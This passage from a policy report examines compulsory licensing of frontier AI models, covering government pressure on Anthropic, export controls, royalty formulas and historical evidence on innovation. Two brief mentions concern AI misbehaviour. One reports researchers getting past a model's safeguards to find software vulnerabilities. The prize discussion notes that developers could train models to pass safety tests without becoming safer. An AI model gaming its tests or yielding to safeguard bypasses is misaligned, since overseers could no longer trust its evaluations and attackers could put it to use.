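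ECTA (2026), a European association of trade mark specialists, suggests a licensee might argue that withholding essential know-how breaches Article 13, which forbids owners from undermining the licensing process. The argument looks weak, because the regulation's introduction states that nothing in the regulation should be interpreted as requiring the disclosure of secret know-how.

The US Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is closer to compulsory access. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its Claude model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted all its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree. If it refused, he would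 declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the act to make it adapt Claude to the military's needs.

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the act's reach depends on what the government demands. The act, which Congress had by then extended through September 2026, clearly let the government go to the front of the queue for a product a company already sold. It also let the president control how companies allocated goods and services and compel them to accept contracts, but governments have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

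The Pentagon could have argued that Claude without the contractual restrictions was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that it sold no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording slightly favoured the government on this point. An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. An order to hand the weights to a competitor would probably have faced the same objection, since Anthropic sells access to Claude, not the weights.

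Both demands that Rozenshtein considers were meant to remove the developer's restrictions. A law on compulsory access to AI would therefore need to specify whether the developer's safety rules also apply to the government.

Rozenshtein also argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic refused, but other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

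### Measures that restrict access

The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept the Defense Department and its contractors from using Claude in their defence work. This was the opposite of its earlier threat to force Anthropic to supply a supposedly indispensable product.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

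The episode shows other developers that a company can lose a large customer by insisting on a safety restriction, whether or not the government has the power to override it.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, on testing models' hacking abilities, neither compels nor restricts access on paper. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials would help choose those partners. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licensing or approval system.

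Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. (An export licence is permission to supply foreigners and is unrelated to a compulsory licence.) Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

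Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to help with the tests, and warn officials promptly about serious ways around the safeguards. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so the order does not explain all of these commitments. But the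 sequence resembles the medicines cases in which a company avoided a compulsory licence by making an offer.

The June order also showed how a home government could block a foreign compulsory licence. If India or France had ordered Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 at the time, the company would have had to break either that order or American export law.

Some foreign governments have since sought more oversight of frontier models. Bello (2026) reports in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could bring states together when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It is unclear how much the June cut-off contributed to this. The proposal concerns supervision, not a right to use the models.

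### What a developer might do

A developer that expects a compulsory licence could offer access voluntarily, cut its prices, leave the country or become more secretive. Data on the first two responses exist for medicines, but there are only scattered examples from AI companies.

Voluntary access is probably the best of these for safety, because the developer can host the model itself and refuse customers it considers dangerous. The terms determine whether outsiders can check the model. Anthropic's June commitments help government testers but do little for independent researchers. Earlier agreements that gave a US agency access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

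In the medicines cases, companies most often offered lower prices. Lower prices would not make an AI model harder to check, and they might help university researchers who pay for each test. A developer can also raise its prices again once the threat has passed. The main harm to safety would come from the lost income.

Leaving a country is easier for a developer than for a drug company. Beall and Kuhn mention market withdrawal as a possible retaliation against compulsory licences, but local manufacturers can still work from the published patent. When a developer withdraws a hosted model, local firms have nothing to work from. The June order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If a developer left a country for good, researchers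 and regulators there could no longer test its models lawfully and would have to rely on results from abroad, which might not cover their own languages or laws.

Greater secrecy would damage outside checks the most, because it would affect researchers and regulators everywhere. A developer could stop patenting its techniques, publish less about how its models work, or use its best model only inside the company. The EU regulation gives developers more reason to do this, because it allows compulsory licences for published patent applications but not for trade secrets. Developers already use some models internally before release or instead of it, sometimes for safety reasons, and Bello warns that the most dangerous systems may be those outsiders cannot see. A government cannot license a model it does not know about, and nobody outside the company can test it.

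A government could reduce the incentive for secrecy by keeping safety tests legally separate from licensing, so that nothing a developer shows to testers can later support an application for a licence. Executive Order 14409 is a partial step towards this, as it requires confidentiality and protection of intellectual property when officials examine an unreleased model. But strict confidentiality could also stop officials from telling independent researchers what they found.

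## How the royalty is set

TRIPS sets no royalty rate for compulsory licences. Article 31(h), as quoted in Third World Network's *Adequate Remuneration or Compensation*, requires payment to be adequate "in the circumstances of each case", and governments have interpreted this very differently. Navarro and Vieira cite a database in which royalties on medicines ranged from nothing to 7 per cent between 2002 and 2018. A wider survey that includes other industries and periods found rates as high as 45 per cent.

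Countries also differ on who sets the royalty. In India, the Controller of Patents set Natco's. In seven EU countries, including France and Italy, the two sides negotiate the payment and a court sets it only if they can't agree, according to *Compulsory licensing of intellectual property rights* (Vandermeulen, Mangal and colleagues, 2023).

The royalty would normally be a developer's only income from a licensee's use of its model, so the method used to set it affects how much money the developer has left for safety work. Almost all experience with setting these royalties comes from compulsory licensing of medicines.

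### A share of the licensee's sales

The simplest method multiplies the licensee's net sales by a fixed rate. In 2001 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) recommended a standard rate of 4 per cent, plus up to 2 points for a drug of particular therapeutic value and minus up to 2 if public money had helped to develop it. The Controller referred to this range and gave Bayer the maximum, 6 per cent of Natco's sales of sorafenib.

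Bayer argued on appeal that the Controller had ignored its costs and should have added a fixed amount for each pack. It also complained that distributors and stockists kept a 30 per cent margin while the inventor got 6 per cent. The Intellectual Property Appellate Board's *Order No.45 of 2013* accepts that the complaint about margins was genuine and raises the royalty to 7 per cent, because one more percentage point "would meet the ends of justice". It contains no calculation linking the increase to Bayer's costs or lost sales. India's Supreme Court later declined to hear Bayer's case (Managing IP, *India's Supreme Court declines to hear compulsory licence appeal*).

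Natco charged 8,800 rupees for a month's dose, according to IP-Watch's *India's first compulsory licence upheld but legal fights likely to continue* (2013). The 7 per cent royalty therefore came to 616 rupees, about 0.2 per cent of what Bayer charged.

A rate of around 4 per cent has some basis in the drug industry. *Remuneration Guidelines for Non-Voluntary Use of a Patent on Medical Technologies* (Love, 2005), a study for UNDP and the World Health Organization (WHO), finds that voluntary licences on medicines typically cost 4 to 5 per cent of sales. But a patent rewards only part of the work behind a drug. Love cites an estimate that about 30 per cent of private research spending goes to the early discovery phase, which is most closely linked to patents. A licensee that receives a model's weights gets the result of the whole development process, so a rate borrowed from drug patents would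 probably be too low.

Owners have also tried to tie the royalty to their research spending. Under an earlier Canadian system, Roche objected to a rate that was lower than the share of revenue it invested in research. The court rejected the appeal because the policy's priority was competition and lower prices. Roche's approach would not work for AI at present. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, against revenue of about $13.1 billion. A royalty set at that ratio would exceed a licensee's entire revenue.

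A licence may cover only one part of a product. In 1998 the Japan Patent Office issued guidelines for government-owned patents that deal with this through a formula:

royalty rate = value × utilisation × adjustment × exploration

The value factor is 2, 3 or 4 per cent, depending on expected profits. The utilisation factor is the invention's share of the product's worth. The adjustment factor, from 50 to 150 per cent, reflects matters such as the public interest and the invention's novelty. The exploration factor, from 50 to 100 per cent, lowers the rate when the licensee must spend heavily on further research or promotion.

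Love applies the formula to a pill that combines three HIV drugs. The royalty for one of them, nevirapine, is 4% × 30% × 150% × 100%, or 1.8 per cent of sales, and the royalties for all the patents total 4 per cent. The same formula could price a safety technique inside a licensed model, but somebody would have to estimate the technique's share of the model's value, and a filter that prevents one disastrous misuse may add nothing to sales.

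### Adjusting for income

A royalty set as a percentage of the licensee's price depends heavily on what the product costs to make. The WHO (2005) edition of Love's study compares two HIV drugs, stavudine and efavirenz, which sold for about $3,800 and $4,800 a year in the United States. The cheapest generic versions cost $21 and $329 a year. A 4 per cent royalty on those generic prices would pay the owner 84 cents a year for stavudine and $13.16 for efavirenz, although American buyers valued the two drugs similarly. The royalty would also be the same in Uganda as in Denmark.

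Canada adjusts the rate, though not the base, when it licenses medicines for export to countries that cannot make their own. Government of Canada's *Royalty payments and Canada's Access to Medicines Regime* (2017) gives the formula:

royalty rate = 4% × (1 + number of countries − importing country's rank) ÷ number of countries

A country's rank comes from the UN's Human Development Index. For a country ranked 165th out of 177, the rate is 4% × 13 ÷ 177, or 0.29 per cent of the supply contract. The owner can ask the Federal Court for more, and the court must consider the economic value of the use and the licence's humanitarian purpose.

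Love's own proposal, the tiered royalty, starts from the owner's price in rich countries, which he treats as a rough measure of the drug's benefit:

royalty = 4% × rich-country price × (national income per head ÷ rich-country income per head)

For lopinavir/ritonavir in Chile, the rich-country price was $7,766 a year, and 4 per cent of that is $310.64. Chile's income per head was $4,118, about 15.3 per cent of the rich-country benchmark of roughly $26,900 that Love's results imply. Multiplying $310.64 by that share gives a royalty of $47.45 per patient per year. On a generic price of $500, a flat 4 per cent royalty would be $20, and Canada's formula would give $15.25.

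Where a disease is very common, Love uses national income per patient instead, which reduced the royalty in Swaziland to 14 cents. Ecuador used the WHO/UNDP guidelines to set the royalty six times in 2013 and 2014.

The main attraction of the tiered method for AI is that a licensee could not shrink the royalty by cutting its price. The OECD finds that AI prices have fallen sharply in every market segment. A royalty on the licensee's sales would fall with those prices, even if the model remained just as useful. But a developer's own price would be harder to establish than a drug's, since the same model may be available free, by subscription, by volume of text and through private contracts.

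### Bargains, shared costs and lost margins

In patent infringement cases, courts often ask what royalty a willing owner and a willing licensee would have agreed on. The owner would accept no less than it expected to lose by granting the licence, and the licensee would pay no more than it expected to gain. The court looks for a figure between these limits, using evidence such as comparable licences and the extra profit from the invention. The rate tends to be higher if the two sides compete for the same customers.

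Court rulings on patent royalties give limited guidance. *Reasonable Royalties*, by Cotter, Golden and colleagues, describes the empirical research on them as largely statistics about the size of awards. In a 2017 ruling on an HIV therapy patent, Germany's Federal Patent Court explained in detail which factors it considered relevant, but Michels (2019), in *German Federal Patent Court outlines detailed guidelines for royalty rates*, calls it one of the rare German decisions to do so.

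Comparable licences are also scarce for frontier models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists licensing fees among the income of China's leading AI companies, so some market exists. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, and Microsoft pays OpenAI a share of some revenue. Neither payment is a good benchmark for a royalty, because the deal also covers investment, computing power, an ownership stake and rights to OpenAI's technology.

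Under cost-sharing, the licensee pays part of what the owner spent. The pesticide award against PPG combined this method with a charge on sales. Love notes that some analysts prefer cost-sharing to exclusive rights for investments that patents do not cover. Cost-sharing suits a discrete expense, such as a test, for which the owner can produce an invoice.

The efficient component pricing rule, which economists developed for networks such as telephones and railways, starts instead from the owner's loss:

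payment per unit = cost of providing access + margin the owner loses on that unit

If a developer earns a $6 margin on a $10 sale and a licensee takes the sale, the licensee owes $6 plus any cost of providing access. The developer loses nothing, and the licensee can profit only if it runs the model more cheaply or sells something better. Critics object that this royalty also protects the developer's monopoly profit. Customers see little or no price cut, although a lower price is usually the reason for the licence.

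### A hypothetical frontier model

In this invented example, a developer sells $10 billion of access to a model each year. Running the model costs 40 per cent of that, which leaves a margin of $6 billion before development and other costs. Licensees then take 30 per cent of the developer's volume by charging 40 per cent less. The example assumes that the developer keeps its price, the licensees have the same computing costs per unit, and the lower prices attract no new customers.

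The developer loses $3 billion of sales but saves $1.2 billion in running costs, so it loses $1.8 billion of margin. The licensees sell the same volume for $1.8 billion and spend $1.2 billion on computing, which leaves $0.6 billion to cover both the royalty and their staff.

Suppose also that developing models costs $5 billion a year, which matters for cost-sharing. The methods then give these results:

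| Method | Calculation | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's scale, country ranked 165th of 177 | 0.29% of licensees' sales | $5 million |
| Flat 4 per cent | 4% of $1.8 billion | $72 million |
| Tiered royalty, country at the rich-country benchmark | 4% of $3 billion | $120 million |
| Natco's final rate | 7% of $1.8 billion | $126 million |
| Cost-sharing by volume | 30% of $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
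| Full payment of the lost margin | 60% of $3 billion | $1.8 billion |

The developer and the licensees would not agree on a royalty voluntarily, because the developer would want at least $1.8 billion and the licensees could pay no more than $0.6 billion. The $1.2 billion gap equals what customers save through the lower price. If a court required the full $1.8 billion, the licensees would have to charge as much as the developer, unless the government paid the difference.

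Before the licence, the developer covers its development costs with $1 billion to spare. Under a licence with a 4 per cent royalty, its margin falls to about $4.27 billion, $730 million short of those costs. Even if the licensees paid the most they could, it would be $200 million short. A developer with development costs of only $4 billion would cover them under either royalty.

The WHO edition states that TRIPS does not require countries to replace the profits an owner would have earned as a monopolist, so international law may permit the $72 million. An American court that treated a licence on weights as a taking would probably require much closer to $1.8 billion, with the government owing whatever the licensees did not pay.

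New customers would let the licensees pay more. Suppose the lower price doubles the licensees' volume, and the additional buyers would never have paid the developer's price. The licensees now sell $3.6 billion and spend $2.4 billion on computing, so they can pay up to $1.2 billion. The developer still loses $1.8 billion, and a 4 per cent royalty brings it $144 million. At three times the original volume, the licensees could just cover the developer's loss, but they would have nothing left for staff or profit.

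Sorafenib was close to the favourable extreme. Bayer had supplied so few of the patients who needed the drug that many of Natco's customers probably could not have paid Bayer's price. A licence on a frontier model might work similarly in a country the developer does not serve. In the developer's main markets, licensees would take more of its existing customers, and it might have to cut its own prices to keep the rest. A 10 per cent price cut on its remaining $7 billion of sales would cost it another $700 million.

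Actual developers are larger than the one in the example, but their profit margins are thinner. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent on revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If licensees took 30 per cent of Anthropic's volume on the terms above, the company would lose margin equal to about 15 per cent of its original revenue, even after a 4 per cent royalty. That would eliminate its adjusted profit unless it cut other spending. It would not be forced to cut safety work immediately, since it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

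Running costs limit how far a licensee can cut prices. A pill costs very little to copy, but a frontier model is expensive to run. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $4 billion on computing to earn $6 billion while GPT-5 was its flagship model. A licensee with the same costs would lose money at a 40 per cent discount. But 40 to 50 per cent of OpenAI's computing for users went to people who paid nothing. A licensee that served only paying customers could therefore undercut OpenAI without being more efficient, which would leave OpenAI with less money for its free service.

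### What is harder than for drugs

A patented drug can earn money for many years, but the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that a model stays at the frontier of price and quality for only a few months. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 brought in about $2 billion of gross profit during its four months as OpenAI's flagship, and that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before launch. On these estimates, development lost money over the model's life even without a compulsory licence. *Up the Stack*, an analysis of AI companies' business models, contrasts this with enterprise software, whose makers can spread fixed costs over decades.

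Over a four-month life, the flat royalty in the example would yield only $24 million. The procedure would also be too slow, since India took about eight months to decide on Natco's application and another year to revise the royalty. A government could publish rates in advance, or let the licensee start at once and pay into an escrow account that a third party holds until the final decision. Love recommends escrow when several patent owners disagree over their shares, because some British courts had made licensees wait until the shares were settled.

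Models' short commercial lives could also make a licence less damaging to the developer. If licensing began only a year after release, the developer would already have earned most of what the model could bring in. The licensee would get an older model, which might still be good enough for many uses.

Costs shared between models are a problem for any method that reimburses development. Sevilla and colleagues find no clear way to assign OpenAI's research spending to GPT-5. Work on earlier reasoning models contributed to GPT-5, and perhaps failed experiments did too. Counting only the four months before launch gives $5 billion, and counting all of 2025 gives $15 billion. A licensee responsible for 30 per cent of the cost would owe $1.5 billion or $4.5 billion, depending on the period counted.

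The cost of the final training run is easier to calculate, but it leaves out much of the development work. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that although GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop once experiments are included. A developer would have an incentive to assign as much shared spending as possible to whichever model the government licensed. Love says there is ample evidence that drug companies make unsupported claims about their research costs. UNDP recommended requiring owners who dispute a royalty to prove their figures.

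A royalty on sales also requires someone to count the sales. Drug sales can be traced through factories and pharmacies, but a licensee with a copy of a model's weights could run the model privately, or build it into a larger product, and report little of that use. American courts sometimes base patent damages on a whole product when the patented part drives its value, but it is hard to say how much of the value of a hospital's record system, for example, depends on the language model inside it. A charge per unit of computing would avoid that question, though inspectors would need access to the licensee's machines. If the licensee instead accesses the model through a host, the host can meter its use.

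Safety costs are hard to define because safety work overlaps with ordinary product development. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Account checks that may stop an attacker also prevent unpaid bills. Paying developers for safety work would encourage them to relabel work like this as safety.

The largest safety cost may be the margin lost when a developer delays a release, which would not appear in the accounts. If the developer in the example delayed a release by two months for further tests, and lost all sales of the model during that time, it would give up $1 billion of margin. An auditor could not easily confirm that the tests were the real reason for the delay.

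### Paying for safety work separately

An ordinary royalty depends on sales, so a developer that spends heavily on safety gets the same rate as one that spends nothing. A government could add a safety supplement, through which licensees reimburse part of the developer's approved safety spending:

payment = royalty rate × licensees' sales + licensees' share of use × approved safety spending

If the developer in the example spent $500 million on approved safety work, licensees with 30 per cent of the volume would contribute $150 million. With the 4 per cent royalty, they would pay $222 million in total, about 12 per cent of their sales and well below their $600 million limit. Each additional dollar of approved work would cost the developer 70 cents. The supplement would protect some safety spending from the loss of margin, though it would not restore the margin itself.

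No government appears to have tried such a supplement for AI, and its success would depend largely on the approval process. A published list of eligible work, such as independent tests and fixes for reported weaknesses, would make it harder to relabel other work as safety work. But it could also draw money towards whatever was on the list. The supplement pays for effort whether or not the model becomes safer, and it doesn't reward a developer for holding back a release. Licensees should at least receive the test results they help to pay for.

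A lump sum would be much easier to collect, because nobody has to count the licensee's sales or inspect its computers. The licensee also has no royalty to pass on when it serves another customer. However, the two sides must guess the model's value before they know how long it will stay competitive, and a large upfront payment would exclude small licensees. A fixed fee also reduces the developer's return on safety, because the fee does not rise when a safer model attracts more customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) similarly finds in a formal model that an AI provider may underinvest in safety if it does not receive the full benefit.

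A prize separates the developer's reward from sales. In January 2005 Bernie Sanders, then a US representative, introduced a bill that would have let any generic manufacturer make any prescription drug. A public fund worth 0.5 per cent of US GDP a year would have paid inventors for the first ten years their product was on the market, based on how much it improved health compared with existing medicines. If a new drug built on an older one, the older drug's developer would have kept a share of the prize money even if the older drug no longer sold.

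That last rule could help with joint costs in AI, because a developer whose safety technique was used in later models could keep earning from it after its own model became obsolete. In the $10 billion example, a prize could also cover the $1.2 billion that the licensees cannot pay. Customers would then keep their lower prices, and taxpayers would bear the cost.

The main difficulty is deciding what to reward. Officials who assess medicines can compare patients' health with and without a drug, and Love reports that Australia needed only 14 full-time staff for its assessments and Britain 23. The benefit of a safer model is mostly harm that does not happen, so judges would have to rely on tests. Developers could train their models to pass those tests without making them safer in use. The money would also depend on politicians renewing the budget, and a developer may have to commit to safety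 research years before it could win any.

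## What forced licensing has done to research and development

Compulsory licensing may help other companies build on a technology, but it may also lead the owner to invest less in research because it expects its next invention to earn less. Economists have studied both effects in a few historical cases, mostly by counting patents. In chemicals, electronics and photocopiers, other companies invented more, and the owners' research shrank only modestly or even grew. The main evidence of serious harm comes from HIV drugs. None of these studies covers AI or separates safety work from other research.

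### Inventions by other companies

During the First World War the United States confiscated patents owned by German and other enemy companies. From 1919 American companies could license them for less than the market rate. *Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compares narrow fields of chemistry in which American companies took out these licences with fields in which they did not, and estimates that the licences raised American patenting by 20 per cent.

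American companies chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. In a 2009 working paper, Moser and Voena checked for this by repeating the analysis with all the confiscated patents on offer, including those nobody had licensed. They still found an increase in American patenting. They also looked at French inventors, who could not get the licences but faced less German competition because of the war. French patenting did not rise in the licensed fields. The result is fairly convincing for American patenting, though patent counts are a poor measure of how useful the inventions were.

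Most of the licences date from 1920 and 1921, but the largest rise in patent applications began only in 1929. One reason for the delay is that German patents often left out essential details. The chemical company BASF had patented a process for making ammonia without giving details of the catalysts, and American companies needed nearly a decade to reproduce it. Winthrop acquired Bayer's patents and machines but could not work out how to make the drugs, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors.

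Bell Labs taught its licensees how to make transistors as well as licensing the patents to them. The research arm of AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system, Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 and began to license the patents on standard terms in 1952. Licensees paid a $25,000 advance on a royalty of 5 per cent of their transistor sales. That April, more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day conference at which Bell explained how transistors worked and how to make them.

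Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, compared how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents with how often they cited similar patents from other companies. Citations of Bell's patents jumped once the licensing began. Companies that had attended Bell's conferences increased their patenting most relative to their earlier level, but inventors who had not attended accounted for most of the additional patents. Both the teaching and the right to use the patents therefore seem to have mattered. Bell's royalty cut to 2 per cent in 1953 brought no further increase.

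Bell had offered these licences voluntarily, although the government was suing to break up the company at the time. The lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and later ones for a reasonable royalty. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, find that the Bell decree lastingly increased follow-on innovation, but only outside telecommunications. A 2017 version of the paper puts the increase at 17 per cent over the first five years. Start-ups and individual inventors built on Bell's patents 32 per cent more, while large, older companies did so only about 6 per cent more. An earlier version, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, gives 7 per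 cent overall, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The lawsuit was about telephone equipment, but competitors in that industry had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. A licence on a frontier model could fail for a similar reason if the developer and its partners also controlled the computing power, or the software through which most customers use AI.

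Xerox had no such hold over its customers, and patents were the main obstacle to its competitors. In 1972 it had about 95 per cent of the American market for plain-paper copiers, and it refused to license its patents to rivals. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 1975 forced it to license more than 2,000 of them, as well as any it received until 1981. Each competitor got its first three licences free and then paid royalties of at most 1.5 per cent of its revenue.

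*Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) estimates that the forced licensing of Xerox's copier technology led other companies to file 160 more patent applications a year, an increase of about 1.4 per cent in the relevant technologies. Established Japanese companies with experience in copiers accounted for nearly all of the rise. Patenting by American companies barely changed, and small Japanese companies and start-ups did not benefit. *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (Charles River Associates, 2026) reports that the Japanese entrants used the technology to build smaller, cheaper copiers for customers whom Xerox barely served.

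A government that licensed a frontier model to help its own start-ups might be disappointed in the same way. The companies best able to use the model would already have skilled staff and computing power, and some would be foreign.

### Research by the owners

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, associate compulsory licensing with a 30 per cent increase in invention by the German companies whose American patents were licensed. Competition is a plausible reason, since a company that has lost protection on its old products has more need of new ones.

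Some of the additional patents were probably of little value. An earlier version, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Innovation*, reports a 38 per cent increase in patents in the fields with licensing, but only a 25 per cent increase in patents that their owners thought worth renewing. The German companies lost patents in one foreign market but kept their home market and the know-how that the Americans lacked.

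Bell built less on its own patents after the 1956 decree, but other companies' use of them rose by more than Bell's fell. Bell also moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business the decree allowed it to be in. It had less to lose than an ordinary company because regulators set its profits as a return on its capital, and because it did not compete in the industries where other inventors used its patents most. The case is therefore good evidence that licensing can help others, but weak evidence about how it affects the owner's incentives.

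Xerox had to share its core technology. To estimate the effect on its research, Mamrak compared it with a weighted mix of Siemens, Bell and Westinghouse, whose combined patenting had closely matched Xerox's until 1972. After 1975 Xerox applied for 16 to 30 fewer patents a year than this comparison predicts. Its research probably declined less than its patenting, because Xerox had less reason to patent inventions it would then have to license. An AI developer might also patent and publish less without doing less research.

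Mamrak points out that the Xerox order was one of more than 100 compulsory licences in competition cases since the 1940s. American companies may therefore have allowed for the risk of such an order long before 1975. If they had already given up some research because of it, a comparison of Xerox before and after the order would not show the loss.

The evidence on drug companies is thinner. In a 2003 article, the legal scholar Colleen Chien examined six compulsory licences on drugs from the 1980s and 1990s and found no general decline in innovation by the companies affected. *Compulsory Licensing: A Confusion of Arguments*, by David Friedman, describes a talk on what appears to be the same research. Only one of the six companies visibly reduced its patent applications, but Friedman considers the sample too small and the data too noisy for a conclusion either way. Most of the licences were conditions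 of a merger. A company that accepts a licence to complete a merger presumably expects to gain more than it loses, which is not true of a company that a government singles out.

### HIV drugs after 1997

In July 1997 South Africa passed a law to make HIV drugs cheaper. Drug companies sued, then dropped the case in 2001 after a public outcry. More than 15 countries have issued compulsory licences on HIV drugs since then. Baik, Lemus and Marshall (2025), in *The Impact of Weakened Patent Rights on Innovation*, treat the South African law as the point when patents on HIV drugs became less secure.

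By one estimate, companies had on average 138 fewer HIV drugs in development from mid-1997 to 2006 than they would have had without the threat of forced licensing. That is 47 per cent of the number in development in July 1997. In phase II and III trials, the later stages of testing in patients, there were an estimated 42 fewer drugs, or 61 per cent of the number in those trials in July 1997.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the threat, so Baik and colleagues used a method called synthetic control, as Mamrak did for Xerox. They took 88 other diseases and searched for the weighted average that best matched HIV before July 1997, mainly in the number of drugs in development. The estimated effect in any later month is then:

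effect = HIV drugs in development − weighted average for the comparison diseases

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. For all drugs in development, breast cancer received a weight of 57 per cent and unspecified cancer 25 per cent. High blood pressure, unspecified infections and reduced blood flow to the brain made up the rest. Before the law, the match was close, with an average of 239.3 drugs for HIV and 239.6 for the comparison group.

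To check whether the gap that opened up afterwards could be due to chance, Baik and colleagues ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each of the other diseases as if it had faced the threat. A disease picked at random would have had a 3.5 per cent chance of showing a gap as large as HIV's for all drugs, and a 3.1 per cent chance for drugs in later trials. They also ran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1994, 1995 or 1996, and found little or no effect.

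These tests make chance an unlikely explanation, but the headline percentages are easy to misread. The study's figures imply that companies had about 290 HIV drugs in development in July 1997 and 232 at the end of 2006, a fall of about a fifth. Over the same period the comparison group grew to 446. Baik and colleagues describe the number of HIV drugs as 92 per cent lower than the comparison group by then, because they divide the gap by the number of HIV drugs. Dividing it by the comparison group's number gives 48 per cent. The number of HIV drugs in later trials rose from about 69 to 102, while the comparison group reached 175.

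Most of the estimated loss depends on the assumption that HIV research would otherwise have grown as fast as research on a group of diseases that are mostly cancers. The result for all drugs is fragile, because the gap is negligible until the early 2000s when Baik and colleagues leave out unspecified cancer. The result for later trials holds whichever comparison disease they remove, although cancers make up more than two-thirds of that group too.

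A rival explanation is the change in HIV treatment. In the mid-1990s, doctors began combining drugs, which turned a fatal disease into a manageable one. A new drug then had to improve on a treatment that already worked well, so companies had reason to spend more on combining existing drugs and less on finding new ones.

Baik and colleagues reply that the number of HIV drugs kept growing steadily until July 1997, about a year after combination therapy took hold. They also argue that combination therapy should mainly have discouraged early-stage projects, but drugs in later trials fell behind as well. Neither reply is decisive. Developing a drug takes about ten years, so a one-year delay is not surprising. The placebo tests on other diseases cannot settle the question either, because combination therapy was specific to HIV. Baik and colleagues also mention other possible causes, including a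 shift of research money towards hepatitis C and cancer.

It is also unclear why a South African law would have had such a large effect. In 1997 sub-Saharan Africa had 69 per cent of the people living with HIV, while North America and Western Europe together had about 4 per cent but were far more able to pay for patented drugs. Licences in poor countries would have cost the companies little directly. For the effect to be so large, the companies would have had to fear that the licences would spread, or that low prices abroad would lower prices in rich countries. That fear is plausible, and the threat probably explains some of the shortfall, but the study cannot establish how much.

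Other research gives better evidence that lost income reduces drug development. *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective* (Dubois, 2025) reviews studies in which companies did more research where they expected more revenue. Baik and colleagues cite an estimate that a 1 per cent larger potential market brings 4 per cent more new drugs. By that estimate, a licence that removed a substantial part of a company's main market would reduce research considerably, whatever happened after 1997.

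### Why the results differ

The cases differ in what the owner had to share, where, and with whom:

| Case | Later inventions included | Market affected | Licensees compete with owner | Owner's research afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German chemicals, from 1919 | No | One foreign market | Yes | Patenting up 30% |
| Bell, 1956 | Yes, for a royalty | Home market | Mostly not | Small fall |
| Xerox, 1975 | Yes, until 1981 | Home and abroad | Yes | 16 to 30 fewer patents a year |
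| HIV drugs, from 1997 | Possibly | Mostly poorer countries | Yes | Estimated 138 fewer drugs in development |

None of these conditions explains everything. By the first three, Xerox should have suffered most, yet its patenting fell only modestly.

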